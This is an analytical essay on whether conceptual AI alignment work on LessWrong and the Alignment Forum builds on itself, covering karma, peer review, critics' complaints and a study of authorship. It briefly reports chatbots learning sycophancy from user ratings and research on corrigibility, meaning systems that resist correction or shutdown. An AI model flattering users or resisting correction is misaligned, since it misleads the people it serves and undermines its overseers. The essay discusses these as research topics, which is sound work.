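# Does alignment theory on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum build on itself?

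## What LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are, and what it means for work to accumulate

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers call the difficulty of doing this the alignment problem. It arises because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a system over many rounds so that it scores better on some measure of good behaviour, but the measure only approximates what the developers want. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them, because flattery earns good ratings. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they have not yet solved it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes attempts to reduce it, though reducing one failure can make another worse. The larger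 worry is that future systems could be much more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended.

Some of the work on this problem resembles the rest of machine learning. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies four papers as highly influential in defining technical alignment research. Each has more than 1,000 citations, and all four report experiments on trained AI systems. Conceptual work instead relies on definitions, arguments or mathematics, and much of it has appeared as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Contributors have long disagreed about whether this writing builds on itself. Critics think the forums are full of proposals that few people extend, test or refute. Defenders answer that a young field needs many proposals, or that people and laboratories do build on the ideas, in ways that someone reading only the forums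 will miss.

### The two forums

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky started writing in November 2006. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his old blog posts as its first content. Those posts, known as the Sequences, are about how to reason and decide better, and human rationality is still the site's stated subject. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also brought the subject of AI to the site. One user complained in a comment on the site's guide for newcomers that most new posts now seem to be about AI.

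Anyone can open a LessWrong account and post on almost any topic. Moderators check what new users submit and decide which posts go on the front page and which stay "personal", where most visitors don't see them. Rejected submissions appear on a separate public page, which the moderators announced in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. In 2026 they began requiring authors to put text written by a language model in labelled blocks. They allow light editing by a model but count heavy rewriting as the model's own text. Software rejects posts that look too machine-written. According to policy text quoted by a critic on LessWrong, this applies to established users as well as new ones.

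The Alignment Forum is younger than LessWrong and much harder to get into. The same team opened it on 29 October 2018 (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). It replaced MIRI's smaller Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, whose posts the team arranged to copy across. In both 2018 and 2021 the team put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living does not automatically qualify someone. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* explains that each member acts as a kind of curator, so the team waits until several existing members are excited about a candidate's work. Since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit posts directly. The team promises them a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection.

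The two sites share a database. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where any account holder can comment. Alignment Forum members choose which LessWrong posts and comments also appear on the Alignment Forum. A post on both sites has two scores, one from LessWrong's readers at large and one from the Alignment Forum's.

These scores are karma, the running total of readers' votes, which differ in weight. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote from a user with no karma is worth one point and one from a user with 1,000 karma is worth two, with a separate scale for "strong" votes. The front page ranks posts by karma and age, so a well-liked post stays visible for longer. Moderators ask people to vote up whatever they want to see more of. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, but posts do not. High karma on a post therefore suggests that readers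 wanted to see more posts like it, but it is weak evidence that they believed it and no evidence that anybody checked the argument. LessWrong's moderators also let users with 2,000 karma delete comments under their own front-page posts.

### How a post differs from a paper

Refereed journals and conferences send each paper to a few specialists before publication, who can insist that the author fix a proof or address earlier work. Preprint servers let authors publish without waiting for referees, though they have moderators, who have recently become stricter. ArXiv, the main server for computer science, now accepts review papers only if they have already been published elsewhere. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) criticises this rule on the ground that such papers are a tiny part of the moderators' workload. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, temporarily went further. Its director,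 Philip Cohen (2026), reports that for about three months from November 2025 it rejected most papers on AI, including theories about AI's future, to relieve its moderators.

Posts on the forums are published first and judged afterwards by any readers who choose to do so. Comments appear directly under the post, and the author can reply and revise. In the FAQ that LessWrong carried at the Alignment Forum's launch, the developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that a forum allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Forum review is plainly faster, but it is doubtful that it is more comprehensive, because a journal referee is asked to read the whole paper and report on it, while forum readers choose what to read and have no obligation to give feedback. A difficult post can therefore collect upvotes without anyone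 having worked through it.

Forum authors also don't have to survey earlier work. The lead moderator's guide for new users on LessWrong recommends that a first post address existing arguments on its topic, but adds that it is "not a big deal" to have missed them. What early users wanted to read may also matter. The launch FAQ includes a survey of 34 people invited to the test version, who rated how often they would like to see various kinds of post on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, while attempts to explain or summarise earlier research averaged 3.7, though the gap is modest and the sample tiny.

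### Salamon's single conversation

The hope that people would build on one another's posts is older than the Alignment Forum. By 2016 LessWrong had gone quiet, and some of its best-known writers had moved to their own blogs. On 27 November that year, Anna Salamon (2016) argued in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* that the community needed one shared place to talk again. She wrote that its members had to "think together, accumulatively" if they were to help humanity survive the dangers ahead, including AI.

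Salamon thought this required a single conversation, in which people reply to one another, share concepts and shorthand, and build on arguments that the group has already accepted as probably valid. When somebody points out an apparent error, the others either take it into account or answer it. She contrasted this with a number of people thinking separately and sometimes taking inspiration from each other. Such inspiration is easy to find on the forums, but it falls short of what she was asking for. She also wanted a common set of posts that everyone could assume everyone else had read. Without a shared place, she warned, arguments and replies would give way to "a series of non sequiturs".

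The comments under her essay include a good objection to relying on a shared canon, which is that a group can treat an argument as established without having established it. One commenter defended the old habit of telling newcomers to read the Sequences because it saved everyone from rehashing the basics. Another replied that, too often, people who followed this advice found their own objection in the old comments, unanswered.

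In September 2017, the LessWrong team posted a plan for rebuilding the site that linked back to Salamon's essay, and the Alignment Forum's team later stated a similar aim. They wanted the forum to be "the archive and library of the field" and a place where newcomers could get up to speed. It is unclear how well it served newcomers. The 2021 FAQ recommended four introductory series of posts. One newcomer who took the list literally later wrote that the first item, *Embedded Agency*, had been a confusing introduction, and that it had not been obvious there was anything else important to read. The commenter admitted that this was one person's experience, but a member of the site's team agreed that the list needed updating.

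One experiment with AI agents weakly suggests that a shared record helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, five agents worked on reducing sycophancy and could read one another's findings on a common forum. When the experimenters removed the forum, the agents' improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum possible. Removing the literature review reduced it more, from 29.4% to 20.7%, and cutting off the internet made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so the paper treats the result as only suggestive. The agents also had a numerical score to improve, which people doing conceptual alignment work rarely have.

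### What a framework post looks like

Most of the dispute is about frameworks, meaning sets of concepts that an author offers as a way to think about a problem. A typical framework post introduces a new term and a picture to motivate it, and some include a formal sketch. The posts usually list open questions for other people near the end.

Here is an invented one. An author publishes a post called "Trellis Goals". Some of an AI system's goals, she suggests, are like a climbing plant, which keeps its shape only while something holds it up. A warehouse robot learns to stack boxes neatly, and every warehouse it trains in happens to have a yellow line on the floor. In a warehouse without the line it drops boxes anywhere. Her formal sketch takes a goal $g$ and a feature $f$ of the surroundings, and defines the dependence of one on the other as

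$$D(g,f) = P(\text{system pursues } g \mid f \text{ present}) - P(\text{system pursues } g \mid f \text{ absent}),$$

with the rest of the surroundings unchanged. If $D$ is close to 1, the feature is a trellis for the goal. If it is close to 0, the goal stands up without that feature. She ends by asking whether anyone can find a system's trellises before removing them, and whether more capable systems have fewer. The post gets 150 karma and forty comments.

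### Four checks for accumulation

Nothing has accumulated yet. Work accumulates when later work extends, tests, corrects or settles it, so that a newcomer can start from the result. For any framework, we can check which of these four things later work has done.

The first is whether other people extend it. Suppose a second researcher proves, under stated assumptions, that training a robot in warehouses where the yellow line comes and goes at random keeps $D$ below a certain bound. This counts as uptake because the proof needs the definition of $D$. A post that mentions "trellis-type worries" in passing does not count, because deleting the phrase would not affect the rest of the post.

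Another way to build on the framework is to test it. For example, a laboratory could train two hundred simulated robots and measure $D$ for a dozen features of the warehouse. The test has to be one the framework could fail. If $D$ came out near zero for every feature, trellis goals might describe nothing in actual systems, and researchers would have learned something from the result.

Comments should help correct mistakes in posts. A reader might point out that some robots draw their power from a strip under the yellow line. Removing the line and the strip together stops such a robot from stacking, so $D$ is close to 1, but its goal may not have changed, because it has also lost power. The definition fails to separate losing a goal from losing the ability to pursue it. Work accumulates if the author then adds a condition that the system must still be capable of achieving $g$ without $f$,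 and later posts use the repaired version. It also accumulates if the flaw proves fatal and people drop the idea for that reason, since nobody needs to try it again. The bad outcome is that the objection gets sixty karma and no answer, and half the readers keep using the old definition.

The last question is whether people settle on what terms mean. Suppose that five years later three people are writing about trellis goals. If they all use the repaired definition, or say which variant they mean, a newcomer can read one page and start working. If one of them means any goal that depends on context, another means goals that developers prop up deliberately, and the third has renamed the idea "ivy preferences", the newcomer has to read all three to find out whether they disagree.

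Work can pass some of these checks and fail others. People may extend a framework for years before anyone tests it, and a term's meaning can settle because only one person still uses it. A framework that is a few months old will fail most of the checks simply because it is new.

### Wrong, useless, or not built upon

Complaints about forum theory often conflate three claims, that the ideas are wrong, that they are useless and that nobody builds on them. Eighteenth-century chemists extended and tested the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and this work helped them find out that the theory was wrong. An idea can also be right and have no successors, perhaps because the one person able to take it further changed jobs. An idea can be useful without anyone recording its use. For example, a researcher might read "Trellis Goals" and decide to vary the floor markings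 in her own training runs without ever writing about it. People can also build extensively on something useless, which is a common complaint about parts of academic theory.

The evidence differs as well. Showing that a framework is wrong takes a counterexample or a failed prediction. Showing that it is useless requires knowing what researchers would have done without it, which almost nobody can know. Whether people built on it is easier to check, because later posts and papers are mostly public and one can read how they used the earlier work. Links alone aren't enough evidence, because an author can link to a framework only to use its name.

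Whether alignment theory builds on itself is a question about whether later work uses earlier ideas, not whether those ideas are good. People can confuse the two in an argument. Someone who says "nobody uses this framework" may only be describing its history, but a person who spent a year on it will probably take the remark as a judgment of the idea's quality.

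## The critics' case that forum frameworks are rarely extended, tested or refuted

Most of the critics contribute to the forums, and they made their case in posts and comments there. They usually wrote from experience and gave few examples, so their testimony is good evidence of how the forums look to someone trying to do research on them, but not of how common any particular failure is. They disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think researchers lose track of ideas, some think the arguments are bad, and one thinks people are too busy attacking each other's frameworks to build anything.

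### Nobody keeps track

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Gavin and his collaborators tried to list as many active research agendas as they could find, an agenda being the problems a person or team plans to work on and their reasons for doing so. Gavin complained that the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost nothing that keeps it from losing the progress it has made. He thought alignment researchers did not know what everyone else was doing and why, or which ideas people had abandoned or merely renamed.

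When he entered the field, people warned him that it was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers did not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. He wrote that five years later the active research agendas had "changed completely".

The list gives some support to the complaint about lost knowledge. Each entry has a line for published critiques. For mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing, the line has seven critics or pairs of critics. For several smaller agendas, it has only a question mark or is blank. Either nobody had publicly criticised those agendas, or the compilers looked for critiques and missed them.

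The claim about turnover looks too strong. According to the same list, people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were "still looking at" reward learning, in which a system infers what people want. The list also describes Steve Byrnes's work on human social instincts as the latest version of a sustained agenda. Even complete turnover would not prove much, because people also leave a problem when they have solved it or shown that it is hopeless. Turnover is a bad sign when the people who leave don't write down why. Gavin was also describing the whole field, much of it experimental. He estimated that about 1,000 people were working full time on adjusting models through feedback, and one on Byrnes's agenda.

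Secrecy may explain some of the missing records. At one point, MIRI stopped publishing its research by default. According to the EA Forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, this left some areas where nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or how the attempts had turned out.

The systems architect Koen Holtman has given a more specific example of work that got little follow-up. It concerns corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In one approach, the system is unsure what a person wants and learns this from that person's behavior, but it becomes less corrigible as it learns more. Holtman thinks researchers could fix this, for instance by limiting how much the system learns, yet he knew of very little later work on the approach by its inventors or anyone else. The inventors had published it in academic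 papers, so this kind of neglect also happens outside forums.

Holtman's survey of the topic also contains a good counterexample to the critics, an idea that researchers extended, tested and tried to correct over several years. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make a system indifferent to being switched off. A later MIRI paper tried to fill in the details and proved that its attempts failed. Holtman then published papers that he says fill in those details, with proofs.

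It is less clear that they settled anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that MIRI had already considered the solutions outsiders publish and dismissed them because they would not work for powerful systems. Holtman, who counts himself among those outsiders, thinks large parts of the problem are solved and says he tried without success to interest MIRI in newer results around 2019.

### Confused arguments and misleading words

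Rohin Shah summarised new research in the Alignment Newsletter, and by early 2022 he reckoned he had covered nearly every substantial thing MIRI had recently made public. About a year later, in a discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, which asked readers to try reviewing each other's work, he said he had often complained that lots of alignment work was "conceptually confused" or stated points without arguing for them. He did not expect a review process to help much.

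Shah gave no list of offending posts, but few people had read as widely. His complaint covered alignment work in general, though he said the research he felt more optimistic about usually came as papers, not LessWrong posts. A member of LessWrong's team doubted that the criticism applied to the posts then leading the site's annual review vote. He guessed that one of them, and perhaps a second, had the faults Shah meant. Shah agreed that some posts were free of these faults. The two disagreed mainly about how widespread the problem was, which neither had measured.

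Another commenter in that discussion went further and called LessWrong "quite bad" as a system for doing safety research, probably worse in aggregate than academic publishing. The commenter wanted the forum to ignore ordinary votes and rank work by structured reviews and by how often later posts link back to it, and blamed the existing system for holding back the "accumulation of knowledge and insight". A developer of the Alignment Forum replied that he had neglected its design for quite a while and that it wasn't working very well, though he suspected his criticisms differed from the commenter's.

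The comparison with academic publishing is hard to assess. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that a four-month wait counts as fast at existing venues, and that they have few reviewers who know the subject. A researcher might reasonably prefer the forum for those reasons, but they don't show that forum readers check arguments any better than bad reviewers do.

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Alex Turner (2024) argues that much of the trouble comes from the field's vocabulary. He borrowed the argument from an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had noticed programmers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believing that the program understood something. McDermott advised them to call the part G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

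Turner listed about two dozen terms that he thinks mislead alignment researchers in the same way, including "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "utility". In reinforcement learning, for example, "reward" is the score an algorithm gives a system's behaviour, which it uses to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In everyday English a reward is something you want, so it is easy to go from saying "we trained the system with reward" to assuming "the system wants reward". Saying "reinforcement signal" instead makes it easier to see that the signal shaped the system during training, and that it takes a separate argument to show that the system will pursue the signal afterwards.

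Turner's evidence was personal. He estimated that such "word games" had cost him about 3,000 hours. He also concluded that other people were confused after noticing their words, talking to them, and finding mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. That is better than judging people by vocabulary alone, but he was mostly checking people he already suspected, so it tells us little about how often careful people use the same words without harm. One commenter defended his own usage, saying he was confident that he meant something Turner would accept when he said that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to maximise reward.

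Turner's boldest claim was that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to word games. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, agreed that many terms were misleading and thought most relevant people agreed, but he rejected this larger claim. They argued over an essay by Ajeya Cotra about how ordinary training could produce dangerous systems. Greenblatt said one could replace "reward" throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold. Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out particular guesses about what the system would want. The disagreement is useful because anyone can write the argument out both ways and check which steps still hold.

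If Turner is right, the forums' concepts have spread too easily. He accused the community, himself included, of inheriting connotations without checking them, and told readers not to trust its concepts. On his own site, where the essay appears as *Danger of suggestive terminology*, he introduces it with a remark about the problems facing "LessWrong's intellectual contributions". This fault is different from neglect, since a thousand posts might use a term without any of them counting as uptake.

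Another reply suggested that this happens even when the original work is careful, because people compress a detailed argument to fit a conversation and the short version ends up relying on its suggestive names. The same person thought Turner was wrong to conclude that the whole community had failed, because a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average work. That seems right about success, but it is less reassuring about whether the field builds on itself, since newcomers have to find the best work first.

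### Theory that never meets a system

In 2026 a newcomer to alignment research published an essay on LessWrong comparing agent foundations to continental philosophy. Agent foundations is the branch of conceptual work that tries to describe, usually in mathematics, what it is for something to have goals and make decisions. The newcomer had studied French thought at college, and reading about agent foundations produced the same "uncanny feeling" as the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who presented his theories in symbols and graphs that looked scientific but had no scientific method behind them. The newcomer found it hard to identify the assumptions under an argument, and found that arguments often ran through a series of metaphors.

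The main example was a sequence of posts by Andrew Critch on "boundaries". Critch begins with everyday cases, such as whether an employee keeps work out of their private life. Later he defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. The essayist liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics made it seem more precise than it was.

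This is weak evidence. The essayist chose Critch's posts partly because they were fresh in mind, and did not identify a failed step in the mathematics or a wrong conclusion drawn from the metaphor. Commenters noticed that the essayist accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism. One listed researchers whose writing doesn't fit the description, including Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and said none of them borrowed other people's ideas without questioning them. The essayist conceded that the examples could be better and said the post was not meant as a critique of agent foundations as such.

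A reply from someone who had lectured on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo made a stronger case than the essay did. The lecturer had written on a closing slide that the research programmes were proceeding fairly independently, that most were rooted in ideas from around 2014, and that the field lacked a great way of building on progress. The theories are supposed to apply to any agent, so the lecturer asked why people hadn't tried them on existing AI systems. One question was whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Another was whether researchers could find the "shards" that formed while Meta's model LLaMA was training. Shard theory holds that training gives a system many separate motivations, each active in certain situations. The lecturer had seen a few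 papers in this direction, but most of them only asked the models questions.

A sceptic could try to answer these questions for each framework. A positive answer would connect the theory to a real system for the first time, and a negative one would show where its assumptions fail. Some theorists would object that today's systems can't settle questions about much more capable ones. That is a reason to give a negative result less weight, but the check is still worth doing.

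The lecturer considered turning the slides into a post but found it intimidating to imagine the reactions of everyone they criticised, so they decided to "hide it in this comment for now". As a result, one of the clearest criticisms of agent foundations is in the replies to somebody else's essay, where readers of the original theories are unlikely to find it.

### Plenty of attacks, few refutations

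One complaint, that forum researchers mostly find fault with each other's work, seems to contradict the others. In a January 2022 discussion of why newcomers found it so hard to break into research like MIRI's, one contributor remarked that most people doing such research thought most of the others were "going about it all wrong". A commenter who mainly published on arXiv agreed that this was true of the forum, though much less so of academic-style alignment papers. This person wrote that researchers in a field without shared foundations can either show what is wrong with someone else's approach or find a useful new one, and that nearly all the MIRI-style work on the forum did the former because social media rewards it. Scientists try to stand on each other's shoulders, the commenter wrote, but the forum was more like "a bunch of crabs in a bucket", where the rest pull back any crab that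 starts to climb out. The commenter added that after about twenty fault-finding posts, a reader could guess how the next would go.

The forum is full of attacks but has few refutations, partly because some attacks don't identify a specific flaw. The reader of the invented post on "Trellis Goals" who noticed the power strip under the yellow line had found a flaw that the author could repair. Another critic might write that goals are the wrong thing to study in AI systems. The author can't answer that by repairing the framework. She will probably reply that goals are worth studying, and a year later they can have the same argument again.

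Much of the criticism on the forums does seem to be of this general kind. Shah expected that reviews of alignment work would repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether the work was worth doing, although he usually found discussion of the details more useful. He also observed that people often accept a piece of work's technical claims but disagree about whether it makes progress on alignment. Another participant in that discussion had the impression that commenters wrote a lot about whether research was important and not much about its methods. Holtman described receiving this kind of criticism. He wrote that a critic who takes it as given that any advanced AI must satisfy certain theorems about rational choice can reject a corrigibility proposal without examining its details.

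Shah guessed that he had spent about six months debating these general disagreements. MIRI published a long series of conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, and one commenter's impression was that many readers changed their minds while the people arguing did not. The two complaints are compatible because researchers can constantly attack each other's frameworks without examining the specific claims each framework makes.

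Attention is also uneven. People on the edge of the field have reported that good criticism is very hard to get. One of them used to post ideas for solving parts of the alignment problem in the hope of provoking someone into pointing out a flaw. Well-known researchers may get more criticism of their general outlook than they can answer, while an unknown author's specific mistake goes uncorrected. Some criticism happens in private. Shah gave feedback directly to authors he knew, and estimated that making it public might take ten times as much work because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

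The commenter's claim that "almost all" of this work consists of attacks is probably an exaggeration. The commenter gave no count and was discussing only one kind of research on one forum. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the common complaint that authors keep proposing new frameworks. Perhaps the same posts prompt both complaints, since a natural way to introduce a new framework is to start with the old one's flaws.

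### A count of who writes, and about what

Through AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv for *Understanding AI alignment research*. They also collected blogs, books and transcripts, but left these out of the main analysis. They took the forum posts in March 2022, so their results describe the field before ChatGPT and the growth in experimental work that followed.

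They found that between 2017 and 2022 output grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. Most researchers had written fewer than five, while six had written more than 60 each. Forum posts usually had one author and almost always fewer than five, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60. The forum's recorded author counts are low partly because the site did not let all users credit co-authors until 2019.

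To find subfields, the team used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. A standard algorithm then sorted the lists into five groups. The researchers looked at who wrote most in each group, then named it. One group, "alignment foundations", covered work on the basic concepts of the field. It was the oldest of the five and appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum.

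The paper reports how many articles each group contained and how many its five most prolific authors wrote, which shows how concentrated authorship was in each group.

| Group | Articles | Credited to the five most prolific authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 163 | 29% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 165 | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% |
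| Tool alignment | 593 | 75 | 13% |

In alignment foundations, Armstrong had 154 articles, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, Wentworth 57 and the pseudonymous Diffractor 44. The shares are upper limits, because an article by two of the five is counted twice. This probably matters less for alignment foundations, where single-author posts were common, than for groups dominated by arXiv papers. The group sizes also need some caution, because they add up to 3,201, while the forum and arXiv together supplied only 2,845 articles.

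In a shorter version of the paper on LessWrong, the team called alignment foundations insular and poorly integrated with more applied work. They based this on a map of the articles, where alignment foundations was separate from the clusters on agents and language models. But distance on the map measures how differently two articles are worded, not whether either author had read the other, and posts and papers differ in style as well as subject. When the team added several thousand more arXiv articles that a classifier had marked as relevant, some of them filled part of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment.

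The study measures how much people wrote and about what, so it cannot show whether anyone built on earlier work. Someone who wrote fifty posts developing trellis goals would look the same in a count of output as someone who wrote fifty posts about fifty unrelated ideas. Kirchner and colleagues followed citations from their arXiv papers, but only to collect 1,679 other papers for training the classifier. They did not trace how the forum posts used one another.

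The 45% has at least two possible explanations. Other people may have found the work too obscure or too unpromising to continue, as the critics suspect, or a few specialists may have spent years extending their own work and each other's. Some of the concentration certainly comes from collaboration, since Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* together.

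## The explanation from incentives: cheap posts, credit for novelty, no required literature review

Researchers may neglect one another's frameworks because forum readers give more credit for a new framework than for work on an old one. On this explanation, forum authors respond to rewards and are no lazier or less able than other researchers.

### How the rewards would work

A second researcher who thinks the invented post on "Trellis Goals" is nearly right could work on its definition. He would have to read the post and its forty comments, learn about the power strip under the yellow line, repair the definition and then prove something with it, which might take weeks. Or he could spend an afternoon writing "Ivy Preferences", with a term and a picture of his own.

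Nobody will stop him from publishing the second one. A journal referee could send it back and ask how ivy preferences differ from trellis goals, but a forum reader can only ask in a comment, which the author can ignore.

A post collects most of its votes during its few days on the front page, when readers can tell whether an idea is interesting but can hardly tell whether anyone will make progress with it. Anybody can picture a climbing plant, but a bound on $D$ interests only people who have learned the definition. One commenter on the EA Forum, which also uses karma, described karma as a measure of how much a post appeals to the whole audience. By that measure, a careful repair of someone else's definition will do badly even if the few people who need it value it highly.

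Readers also remember "Ivy Preferences" as his idea, while a repair would have been a contribution to hers. Two LessWrong users once argued about whether posts deserve more status than comments. One compared posters to film directors and commenters to film critics. The other pointed out that posts and comments are the same kind of text, and that anyone can publish one as the other. That is true, but the film comparison probably better describes how readers give credit.

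The site's profile pages do little to correct this. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito announced a display with one diamond for each post or comment a user has written. Diamonds are gold for curated posts and posts that passed the site's annual review. The rest are green, and darker the more karma the item received. Visitors can see from the green diamonds how much readers liked each item, but not whether anybody used it.

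Status seems to matter to people who post. In the comments under *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, a user who ranked near the top of LessWrong suspected that people think up clever things to say only if others reward them with status. The user was sure this was true of themselves, and found it very discouraging to post and get no response.

### Votes, effort and familiar ideas

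It is less certain that votes favour novelty. One LessWrong author compared five of their own posts. Two posts about social status took about a month of full-time work and earned 71 and 36 karma. Three short posts, which took a few hours each, earned 57, 60 and 121. The author thought this was normal, because the long projects were full of "boring technical details" while the quick posts had stories, rants and speculation. They also had the impression that a comprehensive literature review lowers a post's score.

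Five posts by one person are very little evidence, and they compare effort, not novelty. The author was also replying to someone with nearly the opposite impression, that a post can hardly get many votes unless it is long. But if a month's work gets no more votes than an afternoon's, people have little reason to do the month's work. High scores also don't show that the reasoning is good. In *rohinmshah's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Rohin Shah warned that if all he knew about a post was its high karma, there was a real chance he would find significant mistakes in it. He gave examples from both the EA Forum and LessWrong.

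In 2019 Shah described a bias that doesn't fit the usual account, in which the forum rewards novelty. He was replying to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, in which Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, reported that the vast majority of the alignment researchers he had met at a retreat rarely or never posted. Shah said that much of the forum shared an outlook, which he did not hold, centred on extremely powerful systems, utility functions and exact precision. The early chapters of his own series of posts tried to persuade readers who held that outlook of his view, and the chapter that stated his view got fewer votes. He classed all of the last twenty or so Alignment Forum posts, apart from newsletters and one retrospective, as coming from the shared outlook.

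If Shah is right, readers were rewarding familiar ideas. Another contributor has complained that people's views drift toward whatever is popular, at the expense of unconventional bets. Both complaints could be true alongside the one about novelty if the most successful posts give a familiar outlook a new name. That would produce many near-duplicates, which is roughly what Gavin complained of when he said researchers couldn't tell which ideas others had merely renamed. But nobody in these discussions compared the scores of different types of posts.

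Posts also take more effort than this explanation assumes. One researcher who answered Dai called posting "super-costly", because readers expected the polish of the site's best-known writers. *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a series of deliberately rougher posts, began after its author had spent far too much time editing. So the afternoon spent on "Ivy Preferences" is the minimum, and most authors spend longer. The explanation can still hold, since it only requires a new framework to take less work than an equally well-received extension of an old one.

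The same researcher worried that karma interfered with their research taste and did not want to drift toward the average taste of LessWrong. People like this leave or never start posting, so the alignment researchers on the forum are the ones who tolerate its rewards. This makes it hard to tell whether karma changes how people work or only determines who stays.

Dai thought that taking part in forums could push people to learn about one another's work. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), he wrote that he learned missing background because he didn't want to leave stupid comments, and that commenting kept him up to date with other people's research. He also wrote that some of his best ideas came from combining partial ideas from several threads. But he acknowledged that he might be an extreme outlier in finding participation so easy.

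### Framing and filling

In a short exchange on LessWrong, one user suggested that independent thinkers spend too much time on framing (proposing a way to think about a subject) and too little on filling (working out the details within an existing frame). The user thought independent thinkers gravitate to framing because it has higher status in the rest of the world. Another user replied that people might look for new frames because the existing ones are inadequate, especially in AI alignment, where researchers lack the foundations that would make filling productive.

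The first user then said the remark hadn't been about alignment. They had been thinking of subjects such as forecasting research and the "quantified self" movement, whose members record data about their own bodies and habits. They also accepted that other considerations can outweigh the bias. So the remark is a hypothesis about independent thinkers in general.

Whether a new post discusses its predecessors helps tell the two explanations apart. A researcher who finds the old frames inadequate should be able to say where they fail, so the new post will name them and show a case they can't handle. One who is after status has no reason to mention them. "Ivy Preferences" would look respectable if it opened with the power strip, but suspicious if it never mentioned trellis goals. The test is imperfect, because an ambitious author can attack a predecessor for show and an honest one may never have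 heard of it.

Framing may also deserve its status. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* gives the example of information theory, which Claude Shannon invented at Bell Labs. The theory's immediate value was a new way of framing communication problems, in which engineers no longer had to tie a message's content so closely to how they transmitted it. It did not come with a method for running more phone calls through the same wires, and practical compression algorithms came later. But people remember Shannon's frame partly because others developed it, and a fair comparison would include the frames from the same period that led to no useful work.

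A commenter on Dai's essay argued for filling. The commenter wrote that ideas are common in many research areas, and that the most useful contribution is to take one and show that it is viable and important. That can take far more solitary work than a typical comment or post. But the commenter thought alignment lacked ideas more than papers, at least in 2019.

### Reading before writing

The forums have no peer review, which is supposed to catch authors who have overlooked earlier work. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, harshly criticises most of the claims made for peer review but accepts that reviewers can catch missing references. It attributes anything more, such as spotting something the authors didn't understand, to luck.

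Some people rate review more highly. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) describes a small, admittedly contrived experiment in which the accuracy of people's solutions rose from 39% to 78% after others reviewed them. It also warns that if no one curates papers, readers will go by popularity, a concern closer to the forums' situation. By contrast, Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* argues that reviewing everything before publication is recent, historically strange, and doesn't achieve what it is supposed to.

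Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has described what can go wrong when researchers don't read earlier work, though his example is from a laboratory rather than a forum essay. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran a project on adversarial training, or training a system on inputs designed to make it fail. Its most ambitious goal was to defend against attackers who could use any input, not just small changes to ordinary ones. Critics on the EA Forum called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising", since hundreds or even thousands of researchers had worked on similar defences for almost a decade without success.

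Steinhardt had advised the project. After publishing a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the team tried several simpler versions of the problem and gave up after some months. Steinhardt agreed that unfamiliarity with the literature had slowed the work. The team had been stuck for a few weeks on something equivalent to a standard problem. He thought the team should have decided to stop within a month or two. He had the impression, though he said he was unsure, that Redwood cared much more about related literature afterwards.

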